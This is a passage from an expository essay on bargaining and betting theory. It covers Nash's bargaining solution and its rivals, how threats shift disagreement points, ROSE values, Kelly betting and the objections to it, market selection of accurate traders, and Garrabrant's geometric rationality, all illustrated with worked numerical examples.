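In the example, the second plan has a product of 6 × 4 = 24. The other two plans have products of zero, and every lottery has a product below 24.

Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack. The solution is for Bill to give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, which he values at 2 and Jack values at 1, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total gain would be larger, but the product would fall to 56. When the bargainers can pay each other and utility is proportional to money, the solution gives them equal profits.

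### From the axioms to the product

1. Measure utilities from the disagreement point and find the agreement with the largest product. Only one point can have it, because a lottery between two different points with the same product would have a larger one.
2. Divide each member's utilities by what that member gets at this point. In the example, we divide Alice's by 6 and Bob's by 4, so the three plans become (0, 1.25), (1, 1) and (1.83, 0). By scale invariance, this does not change the agreement.
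3. No possible agreement now has utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery that gave it a small probability and otherwise gave (1, 1) would have a product above 1. But 1 is the largest product.
4. Imagine a larger problem that contains every pair of utilities from zero up whose sum is at most 2. This set is symmetric, so both members gain the same amount. By efficiency, they choose (1, 1).
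5. The original set lies inside the larger one and contains (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, the members choose (1, 1) in the original problem too. On the old scales, that is (6, 4).

Nash used a square instead of the triangle in step 4, which also covers agreements that are worse for someone than no agreement.

### Bargaining power and patience

Without the symmetry axiom, the members can have different bargaining power. The weighted Nash solution maximizes (u_A − d_A)^w × (u_B − d_B)^(1−w), where w is Alice's weight. If her weight is two-thirds, the agreement in the example moves from (6, 4) to about (7.33, 2.93), a lottery between the second and third plans.

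A group may not be able to say exactly how much power each member has. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) allows for this with rules that can select several agreements. One such rule uses a range of weights and rejects an agreement only if the same alternative scores higher under every weight in the range. If Alice's weight could be anything from one-half to two-thirds, the rule would keep every frontier point from (6, 4) to (7.33, 2.93). The rule works like the veto committee, with possible weights in place of members.

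In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950), a paper for the RAND Corporation, Nash proposed another way to support his solution besides axioms, which was to model the negotiation itself as a game in which each player acts alone. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of alternating offers became the best-known example. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns proposing how to split 10 units, and the units lose 10% of their value to both after each refusal. Alice's best first offer gives Bob exactly what he could get by refusing and making his own offer. If she keeps x, this means 10 − x = 0.9x, so she keeps about 5.26. If the units lose only 1%, she keeps about 5.03. As the loss per round shrinks, the split approaches the Nash solution.

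Differences in patience can also explain unequal weights. If each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1% for Alice and 2% for Bob, Alice gets about two-thirds of the units whoever makes the first offer, as she would with a weight of two-thirds.

### Five solutions to one problem

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed the best-known rival in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*. Their solution gives members gains in proportion to the most each could gain, which is 11 for Alice and 5 for Bob. The egalitarian solution gives both the largest equal gain possible. The relative utilitarian solution again adds up utilities scaled from 0 to 1, but sets the zero at disagreement instead of at each member's worst option.

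| Solution | Alice | Bob | Nash axiom it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 6 | 4 | None |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 7.01 | 3.19 | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Egalitarian | 4.29 | 4.29 | Scale invariance |
| Plain sum | 11 | 0 | Scale invariance |
| Relative utilitarian | 6 | 4 | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |

Like the plain sum, the egalitarian solution depends on the choice of units. If we double Bob's utilities, the solution moves to about (6.77, 3.38) on the original scales. These two rules make sense only if the members' utilities share a unit, such as money.

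### Testing independence of irrelevant alternatives

Suppose Alice and Bob split 10 units, each worth 1 to whoever gets it. The Nash solution is (5, 5). If a new law then prevents Bob from receiving more than 5, Nash's axiom implies that the agreement stays at (5, 5), since it is still available. Nash argued that if both consider (5, 5) fair, they should be willing to promise not to seek the divisions the law forbids.

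But the law removes only outcomes that were good for Bob. Nakada and Nakamura quote William Thomson's objection to the axiom: "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?" The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does move against him, to (6.67, 3.33), because the law halves the most he could gain.

The relative utilitarian solution responds in the opposite direction. Before the law, it ranks every division of the 10 units equally. After it, one unit is a tenth of Alice's best outcome and a fifth of Bob's, so the solution gives Bob all 5 units he is allowed. People who reject Nash's axiom still have to decide whether losing his best options should hurt or help Bob.

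Kalai and Smorodinsky replace the axiom with monotonicity, which says that if Alice's best outcome stays the same, and Bob can now get at least as much as before for every amount that Alice might get, then Bob should not end up worse off. The Nash solution violates this condition. Suppose Alice and Bob discover a fourth plan for their business, worth 11 to her and 3 to him. The Nash solution moves from (6, 4) to (11, 3), so Bob ends up worse off even though the discovery only added options. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (7.01, 3.19) to about (7.94, 3.61), which is better for both.

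Giving up Nash's axiom also makes it harder to treat the pair as one agent. Nakada and Nakamura show that, given efficiency and continuity, a version of the axiom holds if and only if the group always chooses the best option by one complete and transitive ranking. The Nash solution ranks agreements by the product of the two parties' gains. Under the other two rules, the group's ranking can change with the options available.

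### One large bargain or many small ones

Like every point on the frontier, the Nash agreement maximizes some weighted sum of the members' utilities. In the example, the weights are 4 on Alice and 6 on Bob, but adding the fourth plan changes them to 3 and 11. If members bargain afresh over every decision, their weights therefore change from one decision to the next, and they can miss gains.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob face two decisions. In the first, Alice could gain 10 or Bob could gain 2. In the second, Alice could gain 2 or Bob could gain 10. If they bargain over each decision separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin each time. Each then expects 5 from one decision and 1 from the other, a total of 6. If they bargain over both decisions at once, Alice gets her way in the first and Bob in the second, and each gains 10. A composite agent that uses the Nash solution therefore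 does best to choose a policy for all its decisions at the start.

### Peitler's case for relative utilitarianism

The Nash solution conflicts with the VNM axioms, because it can rank a lottery above every outcome that the lottery might produce. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, looks for a solution that avoids this. He allows a solution to select several agreements as equally good, and imposes six axioms:

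- Pareto optimality: every selected agreement is on the Pareto frontier.
- Invariance: the units of the members' utilities do not matter.
- Weak symmetry: if the set of possible agreements is symmetric, so is the set of selected ones.
- Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options does not change which of the remaining ones are selected, provided that some selected option remains and each member's highest possible utility stays the same.
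- No benefit of randomization: if the solution selects an agreement when lotteries are unavailable, it still selects that agreement when they are available.
- Convexity: if lotteries are available and the solution selects two agreements, it also selects every lottery between them.

Peitler proves that only the relative utilitarian solution satisfies all six. The proof for two members resembles Nash's, and we can follow it with Alice and Bob's original three plans:

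1. Divide Alice's utilities by 11 and Bob's by 5, so that each member's best outcome is worth 1. The second plan becomes (0.545, 0.8) and has the largest sum, 1.345.
2. Imagine a symmetric problem without lotteries in which the only Pareto optimal agreements are (1, 0.345) and (0.345, 1). The solution must select both.
3. Now add lotteries. The solution still selects both agreements, since randomization brings no benefit. By convexity, it also selects every lottery between them. All of these have a sum of 1.345.
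4. The original set lies inside this one, and each member's best outcome is still worth 1. The second plan is the only original agreement that the solution selected in step 3, so it is also the solution to the original problem.

Peitler argues that a fair arbitrator should give every party equal consideration, which need not mean equal expected outcomes. He cites the American Arbitration Association's claim that its arbitrators decide clearly in favor of one side in over 94.5% of cases. But arbitrators usually decide who is right under a contract, so their record is weak evidence about how to share a gain.

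He also designs a procedure for an arbitrator who does not know the members' utilities, though the members must know each other's. Each member proposes an agreement and states its value to everyone on the scale from 0 to 1. If the proposals match, the agreement takes effect. If two proposals differ, the members vote in turn on the one with the larger stated total. A member who rejects it gets a gamble. With probability equal to the value stated for that member, they choose any outcome, and otherwise there is no agreement.

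Suppose Bob proposes the second plan and states its true values, 0.545 and 0.8. To get the third plan to a vote, Alice would have to claim a total above 1.345, for instance 1 for herself and 0.4 for Bob. Bob would reject it, because a 40% chance of his best outcome is worth more to him than the third plan, which gives him nothing. The procedure thus lets members expose inflated claims. Peitler proves that no procedure can produce every relative utilitarian agreement and nothing else. His procedure produces exactly the relative utilitarian agreements that leave every member better off than disagreement, provided at least one such agreement exists and each member's best outcome is available in a form that gives the others nothing.

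### How the disagreement point rewards threats

When Alice and Bob split 10 units and disagreement gives both of them nothing, the Nash solution is (5, 5). Suppose Alice finds a way to make Bob lose 4 units if they disagree, which moves the disagreement point to (0, −4). The Nash solution now maximizes a(b + 4), where a and b are their shares, which gives (7, 3). Alice gains two units, half of the harm she can threaten, without having to carry out the threat.

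The egalitarian solution also moves to (7, 3). If Bob's share cannot fall below zero, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves only to (5.83, 4.17), but the relative utilitarian solution gives Alice all 10 units. The most Bob could gain has risen to 14 while hers is still 10, so each unit counts for more when she gets it. Replacing the Nash product with another rule can therefore make threats more profitable.

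Nash's original model ruled out such threats, since neither bargainer could affect the other without consent. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations where players can threaten each other. In the first stage of the new model, each player commits to an action to take if the talks fail. In the second, they bargain from the disagreement point that these actions produce.

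Suppose Alice runs a yoga studio next to Bob's drum school. The table shows their weekly profits in hundreds of dollars, depending on what Bob does.

| Bob's action | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Drums at quiet times | 8 | 7 |
| Drums at peak times | 4 | 8 |
| Drums all day | 0 | 6 |
| Plays music for Alice's classes | 15 | 5 |

The last option has the largest total, 20, and they can divide this money as they like. From a disagreement point (d_A, d_B), the Nash solution gives Alice ½(20 + d_A − d_B) and Bob the rest. Bob therefore wants a threat that makes his profit minus Alice's as large as possible. Drumming all day gives a difference of 6, compared with 4 for drumming at peak times, so he threatens to drum all day. When both players have threats, Alice wants to raise d_A − d_B and Bob wants to lower it. This zero-sum game has a single value under standard conditions, so the final shares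 are unique.

The threat works only if Alice believes it. If the talks failed, Bob would earn 8 by drumming at peak times and only 6 by drumming all day, so he would want to back out of his threat. Nash's model assumes that he can't. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, extend the analysis to repeated games in which the players can make contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there.

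With more than two players, groups can threaten other groups. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* presents a model in which every set of players chooses a joint threat. When the players can make payments to each other, two axioms lead to a unique settlement closely related to the Shapley value. The Shapley value pays each member the average amount they add to the group, taken over every order in which the members could join.

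### Choosing a baseline

Alice might reply that Bob's threat should not count. The bargainers could start from several other disagreement points, and each leads to a different division of the 20.

| Baseline | Disagreement point | Alice's share | Bob's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo, if Bob now drums at quiet times | (8, 7) | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| No interaction, with the two in separate buildings | (8, 8) | 10 | 10 |
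| Equilibrium play, where Bob does what pays him best | (4, 8) | 8 | 12 |
| Nash's threat game | (0, 6) | 7 | 13 |

The status quo is easy to observe but easy to manipulate. If Bob expected negotiations next month, he could start drumming at peak times now. The no-interaction baseline removes any reward for harming a neighbor, but it requires working out what would happen if the two had nothing to do with each other. That is especially hard for subagents of one person. Ruth's evening and morning selves have never lived apart, so there may be no fact about how well each would do alone.

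In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, part of the Alignment Forum sequence *Unifying Bargaining*, the pseudonymous Diffractor advocates equilibrium play, where each side does what is best for itself given what the other does. Diffractor objects that outcomes like Nash's encourage everyone to invent worse ways of hurting other people. For example, someone who acquires a weapon that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 for not using it.

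Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that gaining options never leaves a player worse off. The game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve, is a counterexample. If Alice's car has no steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves. If it has one, the opponent can demand that she sometimes swerve too.

Diffractor suggests a fallback in which both sides can coordinate through a shared random signal and neither could do better by changing its own action. Bob's fallback would then be drumming at peak times, which he would actually do if the talks failed. But games often have many equilibria of this kind, and the post gives no principled way to choose among them. It is also unclear what the fallback should be when several groups could form.

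A commenter objected that an agent who can commit to a whole policy has good reason to commit to carrying out threats, since the commitment gets the agent a better deal. The threat is then a realistic forecast of what would happen if negotiations failed. The commenter proposed basing the disagreement point on what actually happens when negotiations fail, but admitted that this is hard to measure when they succeed.

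### ROSE values

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value. In the simplest case, Bob chooses an action and Alice can only pay him. Bob can earn at most 8 by looking after himself, so Alice pays him just enough to bring his total to 8 if he plays for her classes, and she keeps the other 12. Louder drums would hurt Alice more, but they would not help Bob, because they would not raise the most he can earn by looking after himself.

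When both have choices, the ROSE value averages two imagined negotiations. In one, Alice has the initiative. She commits to an action and then pays Bob to respond in the way that makes their total as large as possible. She has to leave him what he would get from his best selfish response, and S_A is the most she can keep. Bob then proposes the best plan overall, gives Alice S_A and keeps the rest. In the other negotiation they exchange roles, and Bob can secure S_B. If M is the largest possible total, Alice's ROSE value is

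½(M + S_A − S_B)

With the drums, this is ½(20 + 12 − 8) = 12. If Alice gained a button that lowered Bob's payoff by 4 whatever he did, pressing it would reduce both the total and the payoff from his best selfish response by 4. She could extract no more than before, so her ROSE value would not change.

Conditional threats can still benefit the player who makes them. Suppose Alice could cut off Bob's electricity, at no cost to herself, unless he played for her classes, and this would reduce his profit from drumming to zero. Then his best selfish response would be to play for her classes and earn 5. S_A would rise to 15 and her ROSE value to 13.5. But a more severe threat would not raise her share any further, whereas in Nash's threat game a player's payoff keeps rising as their threat becomes more harmful.

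The drawback of this protection is that Bob gets the same 8 he would have earned by annoying his neighbor, even though the extra profit depends on his musical skill. If he foresaw this, he would have little reason to develop skills that mainly benefit other people.

ROSE values can also guide members who can't pay each other. In the problem with three business plans, a straight line can touch the frontier at one point without crossing it. The Nash solution is the point halfway between where such a line meets the two axes, which mark each member's disagreement utility. A ROSE point is halfway between where the line reaches each member's highest possible utility, which is 11 for Alice and 5 for Bob. Moving the disagreement point therefore changes a ROSE point only if it changes the most that someone could demand. If Alice and Bob split 10 units and she can leave him 4 units worse off if they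 disagree, they still get 5 each, provided his share cannot fall below zero.

Every ROSE point is at least as good for both members as tossing a coin to decide who gets their favorite outcome. But a problem can have several ROSE points. The three business plans produce three, at (5.5, 4.08), (6, 4) and (7.88, 2.5), so Alice and Bob would still have to bargain over which to use.

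## Kelly betting and the survival of traders

The Nash solution multiplies the gains of different people. A gambler can similarly multiply the amounts of money she would have in different outcomes. Suppose Ruth has $100, and a friend lets her bet any amount of her money on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. She wins the amount of her stake on heads and loses it on tails. She can repeat the bet as often as she likes, so she has to decide how much to risk each time.

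### The Kelly stake

Suppose Ruth always stakes the same fraction f of her money. Each win multiplies what she has by 1 + f, and each loss multiplies it by 1 − f. In a long series she wins about 60% of the rounds, so the natural logarithm of her money grows per round by about

g(f) = 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)

This is also the expected logarithm of the factor by which one round multiplies her money. It is largest where its slope is zero, so 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. In general, someone who wins an even-money bet with probability p should stake a fraction 2p − 1 of her money. At f = 0.2, Ruth's growth rate is 0.6 log 1.2 + 0.4 log 0.8 ≈ 0.020, and her money typically doubles about every 34 rounds.

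| Stake each round | Expected money after ten rounds | Median after ten rounds | Log growth per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $122 | $116 | 0.015 |
| 20% | $148 | $122 | 0.020 |
| 40% | $216 | $98 | −0.002 |
| 100% | $619 | $0 | minus infinity |

Staking everything each round gives the highest expected wealth, 6.19 times what she started with. But all of that comes from the 0.6% chance that she wins ten times in a row and ends with $102,400; otherwise she ends with nothing. Staking more than about 39% of her wealth each round also ruins her eventually, even though every bet is in her favor.

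Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, derived this stake while looking for a practical meaning for Claude Shannon's measure of how much information a noisy channel carries. Kelly's gambler hears baseball results over an unreliable private wire while bookmakers are still taking bets at the original odds. The maximum growth rate of her money equals the rate at which the wire carries information. Thorp (2006), who used the method in casinos, writes that Shannon showed him the paper in 1960, soon after Thorp had worked out the mathematics of card counting at blackjack.

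### What the long-run theorems prove

Kelly compared two gamblers in an endless game, each staking a fixed fraction of his capital on each bet. With probability one, the gambler who maximizes expected log growth eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. Kelly left open whether a strategy that changed with past results could do better.

Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* answered that question in 1961 for independent repetitions of a game with finitely many outcomes. Let K be the Kelly bettor's fortune after n rounds and S the fortune of someone using any other strategy, including one that reacts to past results.

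- With probability one, S/K approaches a finite limit, and the expected value of that limit is at most 1.
- If the other strategy never risks everything, K/S grows without bound whenever that strategy's total shortfall in expected log growth is infinite. Staking any fixed fraction other than Kelly's produces such a shortfall in Ruth's game.
- In a favorable game, as the target sum grows, no other strategy reaches it in fewer rounds on average. This result needs a technical condition that most ordinary bets meet.

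All these results assume that the gambler can reinvest her winnings. Kelly imagines a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put each dollar on the bet with the highest expected payoff, because his gains add up instead of multiplying.

The Kelly strategy can also take a very long time to pull ahead. After 100 rounds, Ruth would have about a 70% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes only 10% on the same coin, and she would need roughly a thousand rounds to raise that chance to 95%. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* (1993) reaches the same conclusion for risky business ventures and undiversified speculation, but finds that a moderate number of rounds can be enough when risk is low.

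### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that a strategy can almost certainly end up ahead without being the best choice. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971), he accepts the theorem but denies that it makes the Kelly strategy best, or even approximately best, for people whose utility is not logarithmic.

His counterexample uses utility functions that are powers of wealth. Suppose Ruth's utility is the square root of the money she ends up with. Her expected utility is then a product with one factor for each round, so her best stake is about 38% of her money in every round, however many there are. After 100 rounds, this stake gives her about 60% more expected utility than the Kelly stake does. She will still almost certainly have less money than a Kelly bettor, but the rare runs in which she has far more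 raise her expected utility enough to outweigh this. If her utility were −1/x, where x is her final wealth, her best stake would be only about 10%.

Samuelson conceded in the first sentence of *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979) that the log maximizer would beat him "with odds that go to one". That result is about how often one gambler beats another, not by how much.

Samuelson adds that if utility has an upper limit and is finite at zero wealth, no fixed fraction is optimal. The best strategy usually takes more risk than Kelly's when the gambler is poor and less when she is rich. A simple example is a utility function that only counts whether she reaches a fixed goal. Suppose Ruth has $150, needs $200 and has two rounds left. She should stake $50 and, if she loses, stake the remaining $100. This gives her an 84% chance of reaching $200. With the Kelly stake, she would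 have to win both rounds, which has a 36% chance.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct but defends Kelly betting as a practical method. He reports a simulation in which gamblers start with $1,000 and make 700 independent bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. Some gamblers stake the full Kelly amount, and others stake half of it (half-Kelly).

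| Result over 1,000 trials | Kelly | Half Kelly |
|---|---|---|
| Median final wealth | $17,269 | $8,043 |
| Lowest final wealth | $18 | $145 |
| Trials ending above $1,000 | 870 | 954 |
| Trials ending above $100,000 | 166 | 1 |

After 700 favorable bets, the unluckiest Kelly gambler had lost more than 98% of their money. Someone saving for retirement could reasonably prefer the half-Kelly strategy.

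Ross (1999) shows that expected-utility maximizers can accept long series of good bets, and that doing so is quite usual. Kelly did not claim to have found the right stake for everyone. He wrote that if the game had to stop after a set number of bets, the right stake would depend on how much the gambler valued being rich or broke. A Kelly bettor maximizes expected utility, with the logarithm of wealth as the utility function, but the VNM axioms allow many others.

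### Averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters argues that the use of the logarithm follows from how wealth grows over time, rather than from a bettor's taste. His approach, ergodicity economics, distinguishes the average across many people from the average over time for one person, and calls a quantity ergodic when the two are equal. If a million people each stake everything on Ruth's coin once, their combined wealth grows by about 20%. If one person stakes everything round after round, she goes broke. The expected value is the average across the crowd, so it doesn't describe what happens to Ruth over her single series of rounds. Her wealth is not ergodic, but the rate at which its logarithm grows is.

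In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), Peters applies this idea to a lottery whose expected prize is infinite but for which nobody would pay very much. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli explained people's reluctance by assuming that their utility is the logarithm of their wealth. Peters argues that Bernoulli had unknowingly replaced an average over possible outcomes with a growth rate over time. He also complains that people who may choose any utility function can use one to justify reckless behavior.

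Critics answer that someone who cares only about expected money can agree with everything Peters says about averages and still bet it all. After 100 rounds, this gambler would almost certainly be broke but would not regret the strategy, because it offered a tiny chance of an enormous fortune. We may doubt that anyone values money this way, but that is a claim about people's preferences, which the difference between the two averages does not establish.

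Caring about growth over time doesn't determine how much to bet either. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* (2022) considers the same 60% bet but divides the average log growth by its standard deviation. Smaller stakes always score better on this measure, and the paper concludes that the gambler should not bet at all. Refusing a favorable bet entirely seems too cautious, but to explain why, we again have to decide how much risk a given gain is worth.

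The theory does better as a description of behavior. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021) reports an experiment in which people took risks roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiplied their wealth, and more as if they had linear utility when gains and losses were added to it. Each attitude makes wealth grow fastest in its own setting. A single fixed utility function for wealth would not predict the change. The result suggests that people adapt to how their wealth grows, but someone who values security over growth could still have good reason to bet differently.

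### Why gamblers stake less than Kelly

Many gamblers who accept Kelly's argument still stake less than his formula recommends, often because they are unsure of the odds. Suppose Ruth thinks the chance of heads is 60%, but it is really 55%. Her 20% stake is then twice the correct one, and her money doesn't grow in the long run. A 10% stake would grow it at about 0.005 per round. If the chance really were 60%, staking 10% would reduce her growth rate by only a quarter. Betting too much is therefore worse than betting too little by the same amount.

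But uncertainty about the odds does not by itself justify the smaller stake. If Ruth thinks that 55% and 65% are equally likely, her overall chance of heads is still 60%, and staking 20% still maximizes her expected log wealth in the next round. She should stake less if she suspects that her estimates are too high on average. That suspicion is reasonable because gamblers tend to bet when they are most optimistic. She could also stake less if she is more risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies.

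### Letting each hypothesis control some of the money

In *Geometric Rationality*, Garrabrant (2022) defends Kelly betting without relying on the long run. Before the coin lands, Ruth has two possible future selves, one who will see heads and one who will see tails. Garrabrant suggests treating them as part owners of her money, in proportion to their probabilities. The first bets her $60 on heads and the second bets her $40 on tails, leaving a net bet of $20 on heads, which is the Kelly stake. If Ruth maximized her expected money instead, she would put all $100 on heads, in effect letting the first self bet the second's $40 as well.

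With this way of betting, it also doesn't matter whether we treat a group as several bettors or as one. Suppose Alice and Bob have $100 each, and Alice thinks the chance of heads is 60% while Bob thinks it is 30%. Alice makes a net bet of $20 on heads and Bob a net bet of $40 on tails, for a combined net bet of $20 on tails. A single Kelly bettor with $200 and their average belief of 45% would make the same net bet. But if everyone staked everything on the side they thought likelier, Alice's and Bob's bets would cancel out, while the single bettor would put $200 on tails.

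The argument needs an extra step when the bookmaker takes a cut. Suppose a winning dollar earns only 95 cents. If the two future Ruths still bet separately, she would have $117 after heads and $78 after tails. It would be better to bet about $18 on heads and keep the rest, which leaves her with $117 or about $82. Garrabrant therefore has the future selves bargain. Their utilities are linear in money, their bargaining weights are their probabilities, and the disagreement point is having no money. The weighted Nash solution then maximizes

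(money if heads)^0.6 × (money if tails)^0.4

which is the same as maximizing expected log wealth.

The result depends on that disagreement point. If the selves bargained from the $100 that Ruth would have without betting, the self who will see tails would veto any bet on heads because she would lose money, and the self who will see heads would veto any bet on tails for the same reason, so Ruth would never bet. The idea that each future self owns part of the money appeals to fairness, and someone who feels no obligation to a version of herself that may never exist can reject it.

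Garrabrant's argument also has different implications from Kelly's for someone whose utility is already logarithmic. If Ruth's two selves bargained over such utilities, she would roughly maximize the logarithm of a logarithm and take even less risk. The long-run theorems don't support this extra caution, and Garrabrant is unsure about going that far.

### Prices in a market of Kelly bettors

Alice and Bob can also bet against each other instead of with a bookmaker. Suppose a market sells two tickets before each toss, one worth $1 if the coin lands heads and one worth $1 if it lands tails. Every trader divides her wealth between the tickets in proportion to her probabilities, which is what Kelly betting requires whatever the prices are. If trader i has a share sᵢ of the total wealth and gives heads a probability of pᵢ, the price of a heads ticket must be

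price = s₁p₁ + s₂p₂ + … + sₙpₙ

At this price, the winning tickets pay out exactly the money that the traders spent. The price is therefore a linear pool of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If the coin lands heads, trader i's new share is

new sᵢ = sᵢpᵢ / price

This is Bayes' rule, with wealth shares in place of prior probabilities. Suppose Alice and Bob start with equal wealth, but she puts the chance of heads at 60% and he puts it at 50%. A heads ticket costs 55 cents. After heads, Alice has 0.5 × 0.6/0.55 ≈ 54.5% of the money, and after tails she has about 44.4%. In its bets with the outside world, the market behaves like one Kelly bettor who gives each trader's theory a probability equal to that trader's wealth share. Critch's machine for two owners shifts its weights the same way.

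If the true chance of heads is 60%, the logarithm of Alice's wealth divided by Bob's rises by an average of

0.6 log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020

per round. At this rate she reaches ten times his wealth after about 114 rounds, since log 10 ≈ 2.303. But luck still matters a great deal over this period, and there is about a 13% chance that she has less money than he does after 114 rounds.

The winning trader only has to be less wrong than the others. Suppose Alice thought that the chance of heads was 70%. Bob's 50% would then be slightly more accurate by the logarithmic measure, and he would gain on her by about 0.0024 per round in log wealth. He would eventually own almost everything, and the price would settle near 50 cents, even though the average of their original beliefs, 60%, was exactly right. Massari, in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, criticizes standard models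 of market selection for this reason. When only the most accurate trader survives, the traders' biases can no longer offset each other. In Massari's alternative, some traders base their beliefs partly on the market consensus, which preserves the wisdom of the crowd under certain conditions.

### When accurate beliefs decide who survives

The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued in the 1950s that competition drives out firms that fail to maximize profits. In 1964 Paul Cootner similarly argued that investors who forecast better would become richer, which would give their forecasts more influence on prices. The claim that markets shift wealth toward rational decision-makers is called the market selection hypothesis, a phrase Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, say they coined.

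Maximizing expected profit is not always a good way to survive. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a 1999 model by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which firms that maximize the expected value of their owners' dividends almost surely go bankrupt. These firms pay out any earnings above a certain level, so a long enough run of losses eventually exhausts their reserves. Investors with mistaken beliefs can earn higher expected returns than accurate ones by taking more risk, but they may still not survive, as Ruth's all-or-nothing stake shows.

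Lawrence Blume and David Easley published the first main result about investors in 1992. Their traders follow given rules for how much of their wealth to save and how to divide it among bets. If everyone saves the same fraction, those who maximize the expected logarithm of wealth end up with all of it. Sandroni (2000) points out in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that if nobody follows this rule, the most accurate traders do not necessarily prosper. Suppose Alice correctly gives heads a 60% chance but always puts all her money on heads. She loses everything the first time the coin lands tails. Bob, who thinks the chance is 50% and divides his money equally between heads and tails, still has money after that toss.

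Saving can matter more than accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob are both Kelly bettors again and Alice is right about the coin. She saves 96% of her wealth each round, while Bob saves 99%. Her better beliefs earn her an advantage of 0.020 per round, but his extra saving earns him log(0.99/0.96) ≈ 0.031, so he ends up with nearly all the wealth.

The later results apply to traders who plan their saving and betting together. They assume complete markets, in which traders can buy a ticket on every possible event. Sandroni showed that if traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, everyone who survives must have correct beliefs in the long run. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extends this to every Pareto optimal division of goods, provided the total supply is bounded. Survival then depends only on traders' beliefs and discount factors, not on their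 attitudes to risk.

We can see why by comparing Alice's and Bob's consumption. Let β be a trader's discount factor, P the probability the trader originally gave to everything that has happened up to round t, and u′(c) the value of a little more consumption. In a Pareto optimal division, the ratio

β_A^t · P_A · u_A′(c_A) / (β_B^t · P_B · u_B′(c_B))

is the same after every possible history. Otherwise both could gain by trading a little consumption after one history for a little after another. If Alice predicts better and is equally patient, P_A/P_B grows without limit, so u_B′(c_B) must grow without limit relative to u_A′(c_A). Because the supply of goods is bounded, this can happen only if Bob's consumption shrinks toward zero. The shape of his utility function affects how fast it shrinks but not whether it does.

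For repeated coin tosses, each trader's prospects depend on a score: the logarithm of their discount factor minus their average log loss from inaccurate beliefs. If Alice's discount factor is 0.96 and Bob's is 0.99, her score is −0.041 and his is −0.010 − 0.020 = −0.030, so he survives and she does not. This matches the example with fixed saving rates, because a trader with logarithmic utility saves a fraction equal to her discount factor. In a later paper, Blume and Easley show that the earlier conditions are necessary for survival but not sufficient, so a high score does not guarantee it.

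These results also limit what Kelly's theorem implies about markets, because they show that a trader can survive in a complete market with bounded supplies without having logarithmic utility. A cautious trader with correct beliefs would fall ever further behind a Kelly bettor if both faced fixed odds and reinvested everything. In a complete market with bounded supplies, she survives alongside the Kelly bettor if they are equally patient, since she can adjust her saving as well as her bets, and prices respond to what both of them do.

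Traders can also learn. A trader who updates by Bayes' rule and starts with the truth among her hypotheses will outlast a comparable trader who doesn't. Between two such learners, the one with fewer unknown quantities to estimate has the advantage, because traders lose money on mistaken bets while they learn. But these models treat differences in belief as given. If Alice knows that Bob has seen a better forecast, she can try to use the price to work out what he knows. In the extreme case where prices reveal all information, Bob's better information gives him no advantage.

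### Markets with missing bets

When traders can't bet on every event, correct beliefs may not be enough for a trader to survive. Suppose Alice and Bob can only buy shares in an orchard, and Bob is far too optimistic about the harvest. His demand pushes up the price. In a complete market, Alice could profit from his mistake by selling him tickets that pay only if the harvest is good. With only shares available, she may reasonably decide they are too expensive and spend more of her money now, while Bob keeps saving and buying. Blume and Easley construct examples of this kind in which the rational traders eventually disappear because they save too little, although their saving is optimal given the prices they face.

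When markets are incomplete, attitudes to risk can again affect survival. Blume and Easley credit Sandroni with observing that traders who have both correct beliefs and logarithmic utility still have an advantage in these markets. Traders with equally accurate beliefs but other utility functions may lose their money to traders whose beliefs are wrong.

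## Geometric rationality and the independence axiom

Garrabrant calls techniques "geometric rationality" if they tend to maximize the geometric mean of some natural quantity, such as money. His examples include Nash bargaining, Kelly betting, Thompson sampling (a way to choose between options while still learning about them) and, "arguably", Bayesian updating. He concludes that an agent can rationally break the independence axiom.

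### Two averages in one formula

Garrabrant's definition starts from a set of utility functions, u₁ to uₙ, with values between 0 and 1, and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to 1. An agent is geometrically rational if it ranks every lottery L by the score

V(L) = EU₁(L)^w₁ × … × EUₙ(L)^wₙ

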